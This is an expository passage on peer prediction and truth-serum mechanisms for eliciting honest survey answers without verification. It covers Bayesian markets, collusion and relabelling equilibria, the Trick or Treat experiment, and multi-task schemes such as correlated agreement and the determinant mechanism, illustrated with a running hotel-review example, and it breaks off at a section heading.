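Moving a forecast "up" or "down" makes sense only when there are two answers. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, extend the mechanism to more answers while still allowing small groups. They still score each respondent's answer and forecast separately, so that neither report affects the other's score. They prove that no such scheme can make honesty an equilibrium for all possible beliefs, so they assume that beliefs are self-predicting, as the peer truth serum also requires. In their formulation, people who observed x consider x more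 likely from a peer than people who observed anything else do.

It is easy to see how this assumption helps. Suppose a respondent who answers x earns 1/y(x) if her peer also answers x, where y(x) is the share that this peer forecast for x, and nothing otherwise. An honest peer who answers x has forecast P(x | x). If she observed o, her expected payment for answering x is

P(peer x | own o) / P(peer x | own x).

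This is 1 for the truthful answer and, under the assumption, less than 1 for any other answer. A hotel guest who saw l expects 1 from saying l and 0.567/0.757 = 0.75 from saying h.

But the assumption fails in the example with excellent hotels. A guest with a five-star stay thinks a peer will give four stars with probability 0.44, while peers who give four stars forecast only 0.33, so she expects about 1.32 from claiming four stars and 1 from answering truthfully. The original truth serum handles this case, but only because it uses data from a very large population.

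*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) removes the extra assumption. Its later mechanism still works for small groups, and it can also elicit a continuous quantity, such as a sensor reading, if the prior is smooth enough. *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) summarises the approach as penalising differences in forecasts among people who give the same answer. If a guest lies about her stay but forecasts honestly, her forecast will usually differ from those of guests who really had the stay she claims.

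### Bayesian markets and choice-matching

All these mechanisms ask respondents to forecast percentages and accept a payment formula that few will understand. Lehmann argues that incentives are ineffective when people do not understand how their reports lead to rewards. Two later mechanisms use the same connection between a person's answer and her beliefs about others, but present it in a more familiar form.

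*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the forecast with a trade. People who answer a yes-or-no question can trade an asset whose value is the share of "yes" answers. In the hotel example, suppose the asset pays $1 times the share of guests who say h. A guest who saw h thinks it is worth about 76 cents, and a guest who saw l thinks it is worth about 57 cents. At a price of 65 cents, the first expects to gain about 11 cents by buying and the second about 8 cents by selling, so whether a guest buys or sells reveals whether she saw h or l.

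The organiser does not have to know the prior, and nobody has to state a forecast, although a person's decision to buy or sell at a given price reveals something about their forecast. The price must fall between the two guests' valuations. At 80 cents both would want to sell, so the trade would not distinguish them. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) adds a stage in which people decide whether to pay for a signal, and finds an equilibrium in which they want the signal and trade according to it. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) builds on these markets to combine people's information about events whose outcomes will never be known.

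Choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec, Riley and Tereick proposed in 2019, keeps the forecast but simplifies the reward for the answer. Each respondent answers the question and forecasts the distribution of answers. Her payment combines her own forecast score with the average forecast score of others who gave the same answer.

Suppose the organiser uses the same quadratic rule as the robust truth serum. In a large population, a guest who saw l believes that 0.567 of guests will say h. She expects the l group's forecasts, which match her own, to score 0.754. The h group forecasts 0.757, which she considers too high, so she expects its members to score only 0.718. She therefore answers honestly and joins the l group. A guest who saw h also expects to lose 0.036 by joining the wrong group. The organiser can briefly explain to respondents that people who share their experience probably share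 their view of the others, and that they will be paid partly for how well those people do. Unlike a Bayesian market, choice-matching can handle questions with many answers.

### When respondents start from different beliefs

With the truth serum, the organiser doesn't need to know the prior, but the method still relies on respondents sharing one. In the hotel example, suppose everyone else gives the good world a prior probability of 0.8, but one sceptical guest, who knows what the others believe, gives it 0.3. After a good stay, she raises her probability to only 0.533, like a guest at the second hotel described earlier, while the other guests who had a good stay raise theirs to 0.914.

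The scores in the first table still apply, since one guest does not change the averages. By her own probabilities, she expects a score of −0.28 from saying h and +0.14 from saying l. She thinks the other guests are too optimistic and will overestimate the number of good stays, so she reports a poor stay. Her pleasant surprise might persuade other sceptics more than another enthusiast's praise would, but the score gives her a reason to hide it.

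Small differences between priors do less harm. If the others' prior is 0.8, a guest remains honest after either kind of stay as long as her own prior is between about 0.55 and 0.92. Under the robust version, which is named for its handling of small groups and extreme forecasts, not of disagreement about the prior, the range is about 0.60 to 0.93. For the sceptic, the reference's forecast no longer lies between her two possible beliefs. If that forecast is 0.757, she would believe 0.676 after a good stay and 0.423 after a poor one. Both are lower than the forecast, so a step down brings the shadow closer to her belief in either case.

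If sceptics are common, the incentive to lie can shift from them to optimists. Suppose half the guests have a prior of 0.8, half have 0.3, and everyone knows this. If the others are honest, the sceptic with a good stay now does slightly better by telling the truth. But an optimist with a poor stay does slightly better by lying, because he also gives the good world a probability of 0.533 and so faces the same expected scores.

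The sceptic who saw h and the optimist who saw l have the same beliefs about everyone else, so, as with the two hotels earlier, no payment based on these reports can make honesty strictly better for both. Choice-matching and Bayesian markets have the same limit. Under choice-matching, the sceptic would join the l group, whose forecasts match hers, and in a Bayesian market she would sell the asset at 65 cents.

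Prelec notes that the common prior can be replaced with a weaker assumption, that people with different signals end up with different beliefs about others' signals. This allows some disagreement, but the sceptic and the optimist violate it. Lehmann finds very different priors in real survey data, so an organiser cannot safely assume that such pairs are rare. They seem especially likely when the question is about a politician or a disputed scientific claim, because people often disagree about what the public thinks as well as about the question itself.

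Witkowski and Parkes have another mechanism, which works without a common prior when the organiser can question people both before and after they receive their signals. The sceptic would forecast before her stay that 45% of guests will say h, and 57% after it. The optimist would start at 70% and also end at 57%. Her forecast rose and his fell, so the organiser can tell that she had the good stay. The method suits product reviews, because a customer can make a forecast before the parcel arrives, but not opinion polls, because respondents already hold their opinions when the organiser first reaches them.

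## Equilibria in which reports say nothing or mislead

Peer prediction and the truth serums make honesty an equilibrium, but this does not show that guests will be honest, because the same payments can support other equilibria, and some of those pay more. Three kinds of untruthful reporting matter here:

- In an *uninformative equilibrium*, reports do not depend on signals. For example, everyone says h, or everyone answers at random.
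- In a *relabelling equilibrium*, everyone swaps the answers in the same way, so that guests who saw h say l and guests who saw l say h.
- In *collusion*, a group agrees on a rule before reporting. If the rule is an equilibrium, the agreement only helps the members to find it. If each member would gain by breaking the rule, the group also needs a way to enforce it.

Any payment that only compares reports with one another has an uninformative equilibrium. If guests must choose from a finite set of reports without visiting the hotel, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, though guests may have to choose at random in it. The same strategies remain an equilibrium when guests do visit the hotel. Because the other guests' reports do not depend on their stays, a guest's own stay doesn't help her predict them, so the report that pays best after a good stay also pays best after a poor one.

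### What untruthful patterns pay

The table gives the average payment in the running example when all guests follow the same rule. For the peer truth serum, R stays fixed at 0.7 for h and 0.3 for l. For the Bayesian truth serum, guests correctly forecast the reports that the rule produces.

| Everyone's rule | Peer prediction, logarithmic rule | Peer truth serum | Bayesian truth serum, information score |
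|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | −0.593 | 1.19C | +0.071 |
| Always say h | −0.278 | 1.43C | 0 |
| Always say l | −0.836 | 3.33C | 0 |
| Say the opposite | −0.817 (not an equilibrium) | 1.95C (not an equilibrium) | +0.071 |

Under peer prediction, if everyone else says h, a guest scores −0.278 by saying h and −0.568 by saying l. Everyone saying h is therefore an equilibrium, and guests score much higher in it than when everyone tells the truth. Everyone saying l is also an equilibrium, because a guest who alone said h would score −1.415, but guests score lower in it than under truth-telling.

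In another equilibrium, guests lie only some of the time. Suppose everyone who saw h says so, while those who saw l say h with probability 0.23. A guest who saw l then believes her peer will say h with probability 0.666. At this threshold both answers pay her the same, so she has no reason to change her behaviour. Guests average −0.541 in this equilibrium, which is also better than they do by telling the truth. The organiser would find it harder to notice than unanimity, because the reports still carry some information about the hotel.

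Under the peer truth serum, guests do best by agreeing on the rarest answer. If everyone says l, each guest earns almost three times what honesty pays. The profit shrinks if the organiser updates R. Suppose the hotel's page starts with 70 good and 30 poor reviews. After about 340 reports of l, R(l) passes 0.84 and the payment falls below 1.19C. It then approaches C, which someone with no information can expect anyway. By then the page is useless, but late guests still have no reason to stop, because a lone report of h earns nothing. Faltings and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each person takes part only once and does not collude. Some later mechanisms remove the profit by scoring people across many questions.

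The Bayesian truth serum does better because it gives guests a higher information score when they are honest than when they all give the same report. Kong and Schoenebeck show that no other equilibrium has a higher average information score than honesty. In any equilibrium, this average is the mutual information between a person's report and the distribution of all reports, given a peer's signal. A reporting rule turns signals into reports, which can destroy information but cannot create it. For example, if half of the guests who saw l said h, and everyone forecast this correctly, the average would fall to 0.026.

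This result covers only the information score. At β = 1, all payments sum to zero, so honest guests and unanimous guests both earn zero on average. The organiser must set β below 1 for honest guests to earn more. However, a group that can enforce an agreement could then profit from false forecasts. Suppose all guests say h but forecast that only 1% will do so. Each has an information score of ln 100, or 4.61, and loses 4.61β on the forecast. That leaves 4.61(1 − β), about 65 times what honest guests earn. This is not an equilibrium, because each guest would gain by secretly making an accurate forecast. Strangers could hardly sustain it, but a group that can check its members' forecasts might.

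### Why relabelling cannot be ruled out

If all guests swapped h and l in their answers and forecasts, the Bayesian truth serum would pay each of them as much as for honest reports, because its formula treats the answers symmetrically. The same is true of any other mechanism with this symmetry.

An organiser might try to break the tie by favouring one answer, such as by paying a bonus for h. This cannot work for every prior. Imagine a mirror hotel, where poor stays are exactly as common as good stays are at the original hotel, and the same holds for every combination of guests' experiences. Honest reports from the mirror hotel look just like relabelled reports from the original one. An organiser who does not know which prior applies must therefore pay the same for both. If honesty paid more than relabelling at both hotels, then

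truth at the original > relabelling at the original = truth at the mirror > relabelling at the mirror = truth at the original,

which is impossible. The bonus for h would help honesty at one hotel and harm it at the other.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove this for any number of answers, including for mechanisms that ask for forecasts. They also show that if honesty is a strict equilibrium for every prior, then so is any strategy in which everyone relabels the answers in the same way. A five-star scale has 119 such relabellings.

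The organiser needs knowledge from outside the reports to break the tie. In peer prediction, that knowledge is the prior. If everyone at the original hotel swaps the answers, a guest who saw l gives her peer only a 0.433 chance of saying h. This is below the threshold of 0.666, so she does better by saying l, and the relabelling is not an equilibrium. It fails because good stays are more common than poor ones. If the two were equally common and swapping them left the whole prior unchanged, even an organiser who knew the prior could not tell a relabelling from the truth. A few questions with known answers, or a few trusted respondents, would also show whether people are swapping their answers.

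Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky, and note that it takes as much effort as honesty. This seems right for strangers answering a question in plain words, where "good" has an obvious meaning. Relabelled reports lose no information, so an organiser who discovers the swap can undo it. With many guests, h makes up 80% or 30% of honest reports at the original hotel, and 20% or 70% of relabelled ones. Unanimity is a much more serious problem because nobody can recover the guests' experiences from identical reports.

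### Payments designed against collusion

If there are two possible answers and the organiser compares each guest with a single peer, honesty cannot pay more than both unanimous equilibria. Suppose one guest's good stay makes a peer's good stay more likely. Honesty is then a strict equilibrium only if matching the peer's report pays more than not matching it, whichever report the peer gives. Honest guests sometimes fail to match, so their expected payment is less than a weighted average of the two unanimous payments. At least one of those two payments must therefore be higher than the expected payment for honesty.

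In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) look for payments that resist collusion by comparing each respondent with several peers. They treat every possible payment as an unknown and write the requirements as constraints. For each signal, one constraint requires honesty to pay at least as well as lying when the others are honest. Further constraints can make particular untruthful patterns unprofitable. A computer then searches for payments that satisfy all the constraints, an approach called *automated mechanism design*.

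Gao, Mao and colleagues explain in *Trick or Treat* (2014) that this approach can remove the unanimous equilibria, or make them pay less than honesty, if there are at least four respondents and each one's payment depends on all the others. The method is to pay respondents most for agreeing with most, but not all, of the others. One of their payment rules gives a respondent $1.50 for agreeing with two of the three others but only $0.80 for agreeing with all three. If everyone gives the same answer, a respondent who switches to the other answer receives $0.90 instead of $0.80, so unanimity is no longer an equilibrium.

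Under that rule, though, three respondents can always give one answer while the fourth always gives the other. The three earn $1.50 each and the fourth earns $0.90, while honest respondents expect about $0.90 each. Nobody gains by switching answers, and the reports are still uninformative. This split is harder to arrange than unanimity because the group has to decide who will give the other answer.

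Jurca and Faltings also did not analyse equilibria in which people randomise, such as the partial lie described above. They found that if respondents can coordinate after receiving their signals, several equilibria always remain, even if the respondents cannot pay one another. The organiser still has to know the prior, and instead of applying a short formula has to compute a new table of payments whenever the prior changes.

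### Making truth the best-paid equilibrium

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, leave the other equilibria in place but try to make honesty pay more than any of them. They consider questions with two possible answers and assume that the organiser knows the prior, that receiving a signal makes a peer more likely to have received the same one, and that the two signals are not equally common. They classify all the equilibria of peer prediction, including those with randomised reports. They then choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than every other informative equilibrium, and modify the mechanism so that it pays more than the uninformative ones too.

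The hotel example shows why both steps are necessary. With the logarithmic rule, there are seven equilibria in which all guests use the same strategy: honesty, always saying h, always saying l, saying h at random with probability 0.666, and three in which guests who get one of the signals sometimes lie. Suppose the organiser adds 0.85 to a guest's payment whenever her peer says l. She cannot influence her peer's report, so her incentives and the equilibria stay the same, but the average payments change. Honesty now pays −0.338 on average, slightly more than the −0.344 from the partial lie that used to pay more.

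Guests who all give the same answer still earn more than honest ones, earning −0.278 each if they all say h and 0.014 if they all say l. The organiser can correct this by fining a guest 0.5 whenever all the others give the same answer. Again, her own report doesn't affect whether she pays the fine. With 20 other guests, she is fined less than 1% of the time if everyone is honest, and always if everyone gives the same answer. Honesty then pays the most of the seven equilibria, but only about 0.002 more than the next best. Kong and colleagues derive the scoring rule that maximises the difference in pay between honesty and the other informative equilibria.

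A larger payment does not remove the other equilibria. A guest who expects everyone to say h will still say h, whether or not there is a fine. The argument that people will choose honesty because it pays best also depends on their being able to work out which equilibrium pays best and having nothing else to coordinate on, such as a star rating, when looking it up is easier than assessing the stay.

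The Bayesian truth serum works without a known prior, but Kong and colleagues point out that its guarantee about the information score does not make honesty strictly better than every other equilibrium. Kong and Schoenebeck have another mechanism that also asks for forecasts. With more than six respondents, it pays strictly more for honesty than for other equilibria in which everyone follows the same rule, though their impossibility result means that relabelling must be an exception.

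### The Trick or Treat experiment

Miller and colleagues expected people to settle on honesty because they have little opportunity to communicate and many would rather not lie. Gao and colleagues tested how people respond to such payments by having 1,988 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, play 861 games.

The players read a story about children who go trick-or-treating at a house chosen at random from two types. Each child has a 20% chance of getting M&M's at one type of house and a 70% chance at the other. Children who don't get M&M's get gummy bears. Each child sees only their own candy. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays each one based on their own claim and the others' claims. The candy is the signal, and the clown is the organiser. A child who gets M&M's can infer a 59% chance that another child got them too, and a child who gets gummy bears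 can infer a 66% chance that another child also got gummy bears. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium even if the clown just pays for agreement.

Players saw the full payment table and had to pass a quiz on the rules. The instructions emphasised that players could claim either candy and that the clown could not check. They played with the same group for 20 rounds, or 30 in the fourth treatment. They could not communicate, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. They received $1.00 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

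The treatments differed in how they rewarded unanimity:

1. With three players, two who matched on M&M's each earned $1.50, and two who matched on gummy bears each earned $1.20. A mismatch paid $0.10 or $0.30.
2. With three players, any match paid $1.50 and any mismatch $0.10.
3. With four players, the rule described above made unanimity unstable but allowed a three-to-one split.
4. With four players, unanimity was an equilibrium but paid only $0.15.

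Gao and colleagues inferred each player's strategy from their sequence of actions using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that estimates unobserved states. A simpler method that compared the reports directly with each equilibrium gave almost identical results.

| Treatment | Expected pay if all are honest | Average pay earned | Games that settled on fixed answers | Games that settled on honesty |
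|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.13 | about 46% on M&M's | 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.05 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.87 | under 5% on a three-to-one split | none |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.57 | under 2% on M&M's | none |

In the first treatment, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout and another third switched to doing so during the game. Gao and colleagues designed the second treatment to make coordination harder by paying the same for either unanimous answer, but this only delayed coordination. Twice as many players started out honest (32%, compared with 16%), then noticed that gummy bears were slightly more common and switched to that answer. Several explained this reasoning in the exit survey.

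The collusion-resistant payments in the third and fourth treatments prevented unanimity, as intended, but did not make most players honest. In the third treatment, more than half of the players used a strategy close to answering at random, and about 11% of games appeared to reach an equilibrium in which everyone did so. Only 20% of players were honest throughout. In the fourth treatment, honesty paid more than three times as much as unanimity, but only 16% of players were honest throughout.

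Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. The payment rule was not the only difference in this comparison, because these people also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. But the gap is large, and it suggests that showing people a payment table can make them look for a profitable strategy when they would otherwise have just answered the question.

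Lehmann notes that the conditions also favoured flat pay, because reporting a candy takes no effort. Kong and colleagues object that the players were told only the payments and not that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real surveyor would have good reason to tell them. But in the first two treatments, the honest equilibrium paid less than the one the players found for themselves.

The experiment only partly supports one possible defense of peer prediction, that coordination is much harder when people cannot talk to each other or play repeatedly, as in most surveys. Players in the first treatment could coordinate without talking, because the payment table was enough to show them which answer to choose. Repetition did matter, since only 8% of games in that treatment began in the M&M's equilibrium and the share rose to about 46% as players watched what the others claimed. Gao and colleagues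 suggest matching players with new partners in every round to reduce this effect.

A single round would have produced fewer unanimous groups, but most players would still not have followed a truthful strategy. In the first treatment, a third of the players claimed M&M's from the first round, before they had seen anyone else's claims, and only 16% started with the honest strategy. The later rounds are a better guide to behavior when the same people review many products, or when developers train a language model on such payments over many rounds.

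## Scoring across many questions with mutual information

When two guests both say h, the organiser cannot tell whether both had good stays or both say h about every hotel. If the same people answer several similar questions, he can see how often one person's answer to one question matches another person's answer to a *different* question, where no common experience could have produced the match. He can then pay only for agreement beyond that level.

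Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, built a mechanism on this idea for questions with two possible answers. They had in mind work such as flagging offensive images or grading other students' assignments, where each person judges many items and may be tempted to do so without looking. Suppose Anna reviews hotels 1 and 2, while Ben reviews hotels 1 and 3. The organiser pays each a bonus of 1 if their reports on hotel 1 match, and charges each a penalty of 1 if Anna's report on hotel 2 matches Ben's on hotel 3. Over a longer list of hotels, each of Anna's reports counts once towards a bonus and once towards a penalty.

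Suppose every hotel follows the running example. Two honest guests match on a shared hotel with probability 0.53 + 0.13 = 0.66. Their reports on different hotels are independent, so those match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Honest guests therefore earn 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08 on average. Guests who always say h get every bonus and every penalty, so they earn 0. Guests who answer by tossing a coin also earn 0 on average, even if the coin is biased.

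To see why no other rule does better, let a be the difference between Anna's probability of saying h after a good stay and after a poor one, and let b be the same difference for Ben. Their average payment is 0.08ab. Since a and b lie between −1 and 1, this average can't exceed 0.08, and it reaches 0.08 only if both guests are honest or both swap the two answers. In the partial lie that paid better than honesty under the logarithmic rule, guests who saw l said h with probability 0.23. Under this scoring, that lie pays only 0.08 × 0.77² = 0.047 on average.

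### Learning the base rate from other answers

A guest who saw l expects her peer to say l with probability 0.433 on the same hotel and 0.3 on a different one. Saying l therefore earns her 0.133 on average, while a false h earns 0.567 − 0.7 = −0.133. After a good stay, telling the truth earns her 0.057. She now does best by giving the answer that her stay has made more likely than usual from her peer, whereas plain agreement rewarded whichever answer her peer was more likely to give.

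The organiser does not need to know the prior, because the answers about other hotels show how common each report is. This avoids the earlier impossibility result for minimal mechanisms, in which a guest with a poor stay at one hotel and a guest with a good stay at another both put the chance of their peer saying h at 0.567. If each guest reviews several hotels of her own kind, the organiser can tell the two guests apart by the usual share of h, which is 0.70 for the first kind of hotel and 0.45 for the second. The guest with the poor stay then does better by saying l, and the guest with the good stay does better by saying h.

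The sceptic who misreported a good stay under the Bayesian truth serum also becomes honest. She gives a peer only a 0.567 chance of saying h, but that is up from 0.45 before her stay. Respondents can have different priors as long as each thinks the hotels look alike in advance and that her own good stay makes a peer's good stay more likely.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also let people choose how hard to work. In the hotel example, the average payment for honest work is

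2 × P(good) × P(bad) × (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.08,

and a guest who skips a hotel and guesses earns nothing from that report. Multiplying the payments by 12.5 therefore covers $1 of effort per hotel, and each payment then varies by $25, compared with $44 under the logarithmic rule. The formula also shows where the method is weak. If 99% of hotels are good, the average payment falls to 0.005, and the organiser needs a multiplier of about 200.

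Honesty with full effort is the best-paid equilibrium, even when people differ in ability. Everyone saying h is also an equilibrium, since each guest then earns 0 whatever she does. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance, however small, that each task has a trusted rater who is right more often than not. A guest can then gain by looking at the hotel and reporting her opinion. But if trusted raters are rare, the gain is small, and the organiser must multiply the payments by much more to cover her effort.

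### More than two answers

When questions have more possible answers, paying for exact matches can reward people for reporting different experiences as the same. In the earlier example of excellent and ordinary hotels, a guest who had a four-star stay thinks her peer is more likely than usual to have had a five-star stay. Honest guests score 0.047 on average. If they all report five stars after any four- or five-star stay, they score 0.061 on average, and the organiser can no longer tell the two kinds of stay apart.

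In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues show that exact matching works when seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely from a peer. This is plausible when the question is whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks, but not when the labels include both "ape" and "monkey". They examined 325,523 peer assessments of 104 assignment questions in 17 online courses, taking the reported grades as a fair guide to what the graders thought. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. The condition can fail because a grader who gives an essay 2 out of 5 has reason to expect 3s as well as 2s from others.

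Their *correlated agreement* mechanism changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers x and y, the organiser needs to know the sign of

Δ(x, y) = P(x, y) − P(x)P(y),

which is positive if the two answers occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict. For the excellent and ordinary hotels, the values are:

| | Peer below four stars | Peer four stars | Peer five stars |
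|---|---|---|---|
| **Own stay below four stars** | +0.030 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| **Own stay four stars** | −0.010 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
| **Own stay five stars** | −0.020 | +0.007 | +0.013 |

The organiser treats two reports as matching whenever their entry is positive, for both bonuses and penalties. A report of four stars therefore matches a report of five, and guests no longer gain by merging the two into one rating.

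If both guests are honest, their average payment is the sum of the positive entries, 0.061. Any other pair of deterministic rules also pays the sum of some set of entries, which can't exceed the sum of all the positive ones. Randomised rules pay an average of such sums, so they can't pay more either. If one guest always gives the same answer, her peer's reports determine which whole columns are added, and she earns zero because every column sums to zero. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee *informed truthfulness*, meaning that no pattern of reporting pays more than honesty, and any pattern in which someone ignores her signal pays strictly less.

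The guarantee allows ties between honesty and other informative patterns. The rows for four and five stars have the same signs, so a guest with a four-star stay loses nothing by reporting five. Shnayder and colleagues accept this because a guest who has already done the work has no reason to lie. In about half of the 104 questions, no two grades had the same signs, and in those questions honest reporting earned strictly more than any other pattern except certain relabellings. Shnayder and colleagues also construct cases with three answers where no payment of this bonus-and-penalty form can give honesty that strict advantage, even if the organiser knows every entry in the table.

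If the organiser knows the signs, two people and three questions are enough. Otherwise he can estimate them by splitting the questions in half and using the reports on each half to decide what counts as a match in the other. Respondents could distort the estimates by lying, but they would not gain, because no strategy earns more under any table of matches than honesty earns under the correct one. Estimating the signs can take a lot of data, since the number of questions that Shnayder and colleagues require grows with the cube of the number of possible answers and quadruples when the organiser halves the error he will tolerate.

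### Paying for information

All these payments measure how far two people's reports depart from independence. In both the two-answer hotel example and the three-answer one, the highest average payment is half the sum of the absolute values of Δ. Kong and Schoenebeck place this quantity in a larger family of measures that includes ordinary mutual information, and propose paying each person the mutual information between her reports and a peer's.

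The argument for honesty rests on the *data processing inequality*. If X is a guest's signal, Y is her peer's report and s(X) is whatever she chooses to report, then

I(s(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

As with the Bayesian truth serum, a reporting rule can lose information but cannot add any. The inequality holds whatever rule the peer follows, so honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that no other strategy pays more whatever the others do. This is stronger than an equilibrium, which only requires honesty to be a best reply to honest peers. A guest who garbles her reports also lowers the average payment of the peers the organiser compares with her.

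The table shows what a hotel guest earns if her peer is honest. The third column uses natural logarithms.

| Her rule | Bonus and penalty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.08 | 0.0175 |
| Say h half the time after a poor stay | 0.04 | 0.0071 |
| Always say h | 0 | 0 |
| Say the opposite | −0.08 | 0.0175 |

The last row shows the trade-off that comes with dominance. Under the bonus-and-penalty scheme, a guest loses money if only she swaps her answers, but so does an honest guest whose peer has swapped his. With mutual information, neither loses money, because swapped reports are as informative as honest ones.

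Making honesty a dominant strategy also doesn't ensure that people make an effort. If everyone else always says h, a guest earns zero for any report, including an honest one, so she does better to stay at home and save herself the effort. Kong and Schoenebeck show that each person works if she expects enough others to work and report honestly, and that the number she requires rises with the effort the work takes her.

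To pay people this way, the organiser needs to know the joint distribution of their reports, but he sees only a sample. An estimate of mutual information from a few questions is biased. Two people who guess independently about ten hotels will usually show some association by chance, and both the absolute values and the logarithmic formula give a positive score whether that association is positive or negative. The bias disappears only as the number of questions grows without limit. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) reduces the number of questions needed by learning the scoring function from the reports, but its guarantee is still approximate.

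### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, solved this problem with a different measure of association. The joint table for two honest guests in the running example has the determinant

0.53 × 0.13 − 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.04.

Anna's reporting rule multiplies the determinant by a, the same difference in probabilities as before. This factor is 0 if she always says h, 0.5 if she says h half the time after a poor stay but is otherwise honest, and −1 if she swaps the answers. Ben's rule multiplies the determinant by b in the same way. With more answers, each person's rule is a matrix of probabilities whose determinant lies between −1 and 1, and it equals −1 or 1 only if the person reports honestly or relabels the answers.

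A determinant is useful here because computing it takes only multiplication and addition, so the organiser can estimate it without bias from a few questions. He divides the hotels that both guests have reviewed into two groups. For each group, he counts how often each pair of answers occurred and takes the determinant of the table of counts. He then pays the product of the two determinants.

The score multiplies two determinants because a single one would be negative if Ben swapped his answers, and Anna would then lose by being honest. The average of the product is proportional to a² × 0.04² × b², so honesty is best for Anna whatever Ben does. The groups must contain different hotels so that the two determinants are independent, which makes the average of their product equal to the product of their averages.

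If there are C possible answers, each group needs at least C questions, because a table built from fewer always has a determinant of zero. The two groups together therefore need at least 2C questions, which means four for a choice between h and l and ten for a five-star scale. No earlier mechanism had made honesty a dominant strategy with a finite number of questions. This one also needs only two respondents and no knowledge of the prior.

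With so few questions, though, the payments are extremely noisy. Suppose Anna and Ben review four hotels, two in each group. If each of them gives both answers within a group, its determinant is 1 when they agree on both hotels and −1 when they disagree on both. If either gives the same answer twice, it is 0. The determinant averages 0.08, so the product of the two averages 0.0064. To pay an honest guest $4 on average, the organiser must multiply the product by 625. The guest then receives nothing about 96% of the time, gains $625 about 2.2% of the time and owes $625 about 1.6% of the time.

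The determinant can also be zero when everyone is honest. This happens in the example of excellent and ordinary hotels, because there are three possible answers but only two kinds of hotel. Every report then earns zero on average, so nobody has a reason to work. The organiser could combine some of the ratings but would then learn less. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) looks for other polynomial measures that, like the determinant, fall when people garble their reports.

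### One question and three respondents

An organiser with only one question cannot learn the base rate from other answers, but he can ask someone for it. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, give three people different roles. The *target* reports his signal, the *source* reports hers, and the *expert* predicts the target's report with the help of what the source has said. The source receives

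log P(target | source) − log P(target),

which is the improvement in the expert's logarithmic score after hearing her report.

Suppose the expert has not stayed at the hotel but knows how the guests' experiences are related. She first gives the target a 0.7 chance of saying h, and updates this to 0.757 if the source says h or 0.567 if the source says l. A source who saw l expects a score of +0.040 from saying l and −0.047 from saying h. A source who saw h expects +0.008 from saying h and −0.071 from saying l. Honest sources average 0.0175, the same as the mutual information in the table above. If the expert has stayed at the hotel, she already knows some of what the source can tell her, and the average falls to 0.0135.

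This is close to the original peer prediction method, except that a respondent supplies the forecasts that the organiser used to compute from a known prior. The expert has a reason to forecast honestly because the logarithmic rule is proper. The same formula can also reward the target. By Bayes' rule,

log P(target | source) − log P(target) = log P(source | target) − log P(source),

so the payment also measures how well the target's signal predicts the source's. This identity is special to the logarithmic rule, on which Schoenebeck and Yu's proofs depend.

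They prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium and that it pays strictly more than any other equilibrium, except those in which people relabel their signals. The mechanism needs only three people, and their signals can follow different patterns, as when one guest is harder to please than another. The drawback is that the mechanism is no longer minimal, because somebody must forecast another person's answer and understand how one guest's stay relates to another's.

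### Scoring forecasts against noisy peers

Sometimes the organiser wants a probability instead of an answer, such as the chance that a published study would replicate. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) scores such forecasts against a peer's report, which it treats as an unreliable record of the outcome. An organiser who knows how often the record is wrong can correct for the errors.

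In the hotel example, an honest guest says l at 20% of good hotels and h at 30% of bad ones. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that a hotel is good, and write S(good) and S(bad) for what a proper scoring rule would pay her in each case. The organiser pays

1.4 S(good) − 0.4 S(bad) if the peer says h,

1.6 S(bad) − 0.6 S(good) if the peer says l.

The payments average exactly S(good) at a good hotel, where the peer says h with probability 0.8, and S(bad) at a bad hotel. The forecaster therefore expects the same score as if the organiser knew the truth, so she does best by stating her real belief. The correction makes the payments noisier, and this noise grows without limit as the peer's reports become less informative.

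The organiser usually has to estimate the error rates. Across many hotels, he can observe that one guest says h 70% of the time, two guests both say h 53% of the time, and three all say h 41.5% of the time. The only mixture that fits these figures is one in which 80% of hotels have an h rate of 0.8 and 20% have a rate of 0.3. But he can't tell from the figures which group is good, since the guests might be swapping their answers. Liu and colleagues resolve this with one bit of outside knowledge, namely whether the event happens more or less than half the time.

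With enough questions and forecasters, honesty is then a dominant strategy. In 14 datasets of human forecasts, the rule assessed forecasters' true accuracy better than other peer prediction methods did. This supports using the rule to identify good forecasters, but does not show how people would behave if the rule determined their pay.

### The cost of using several questions

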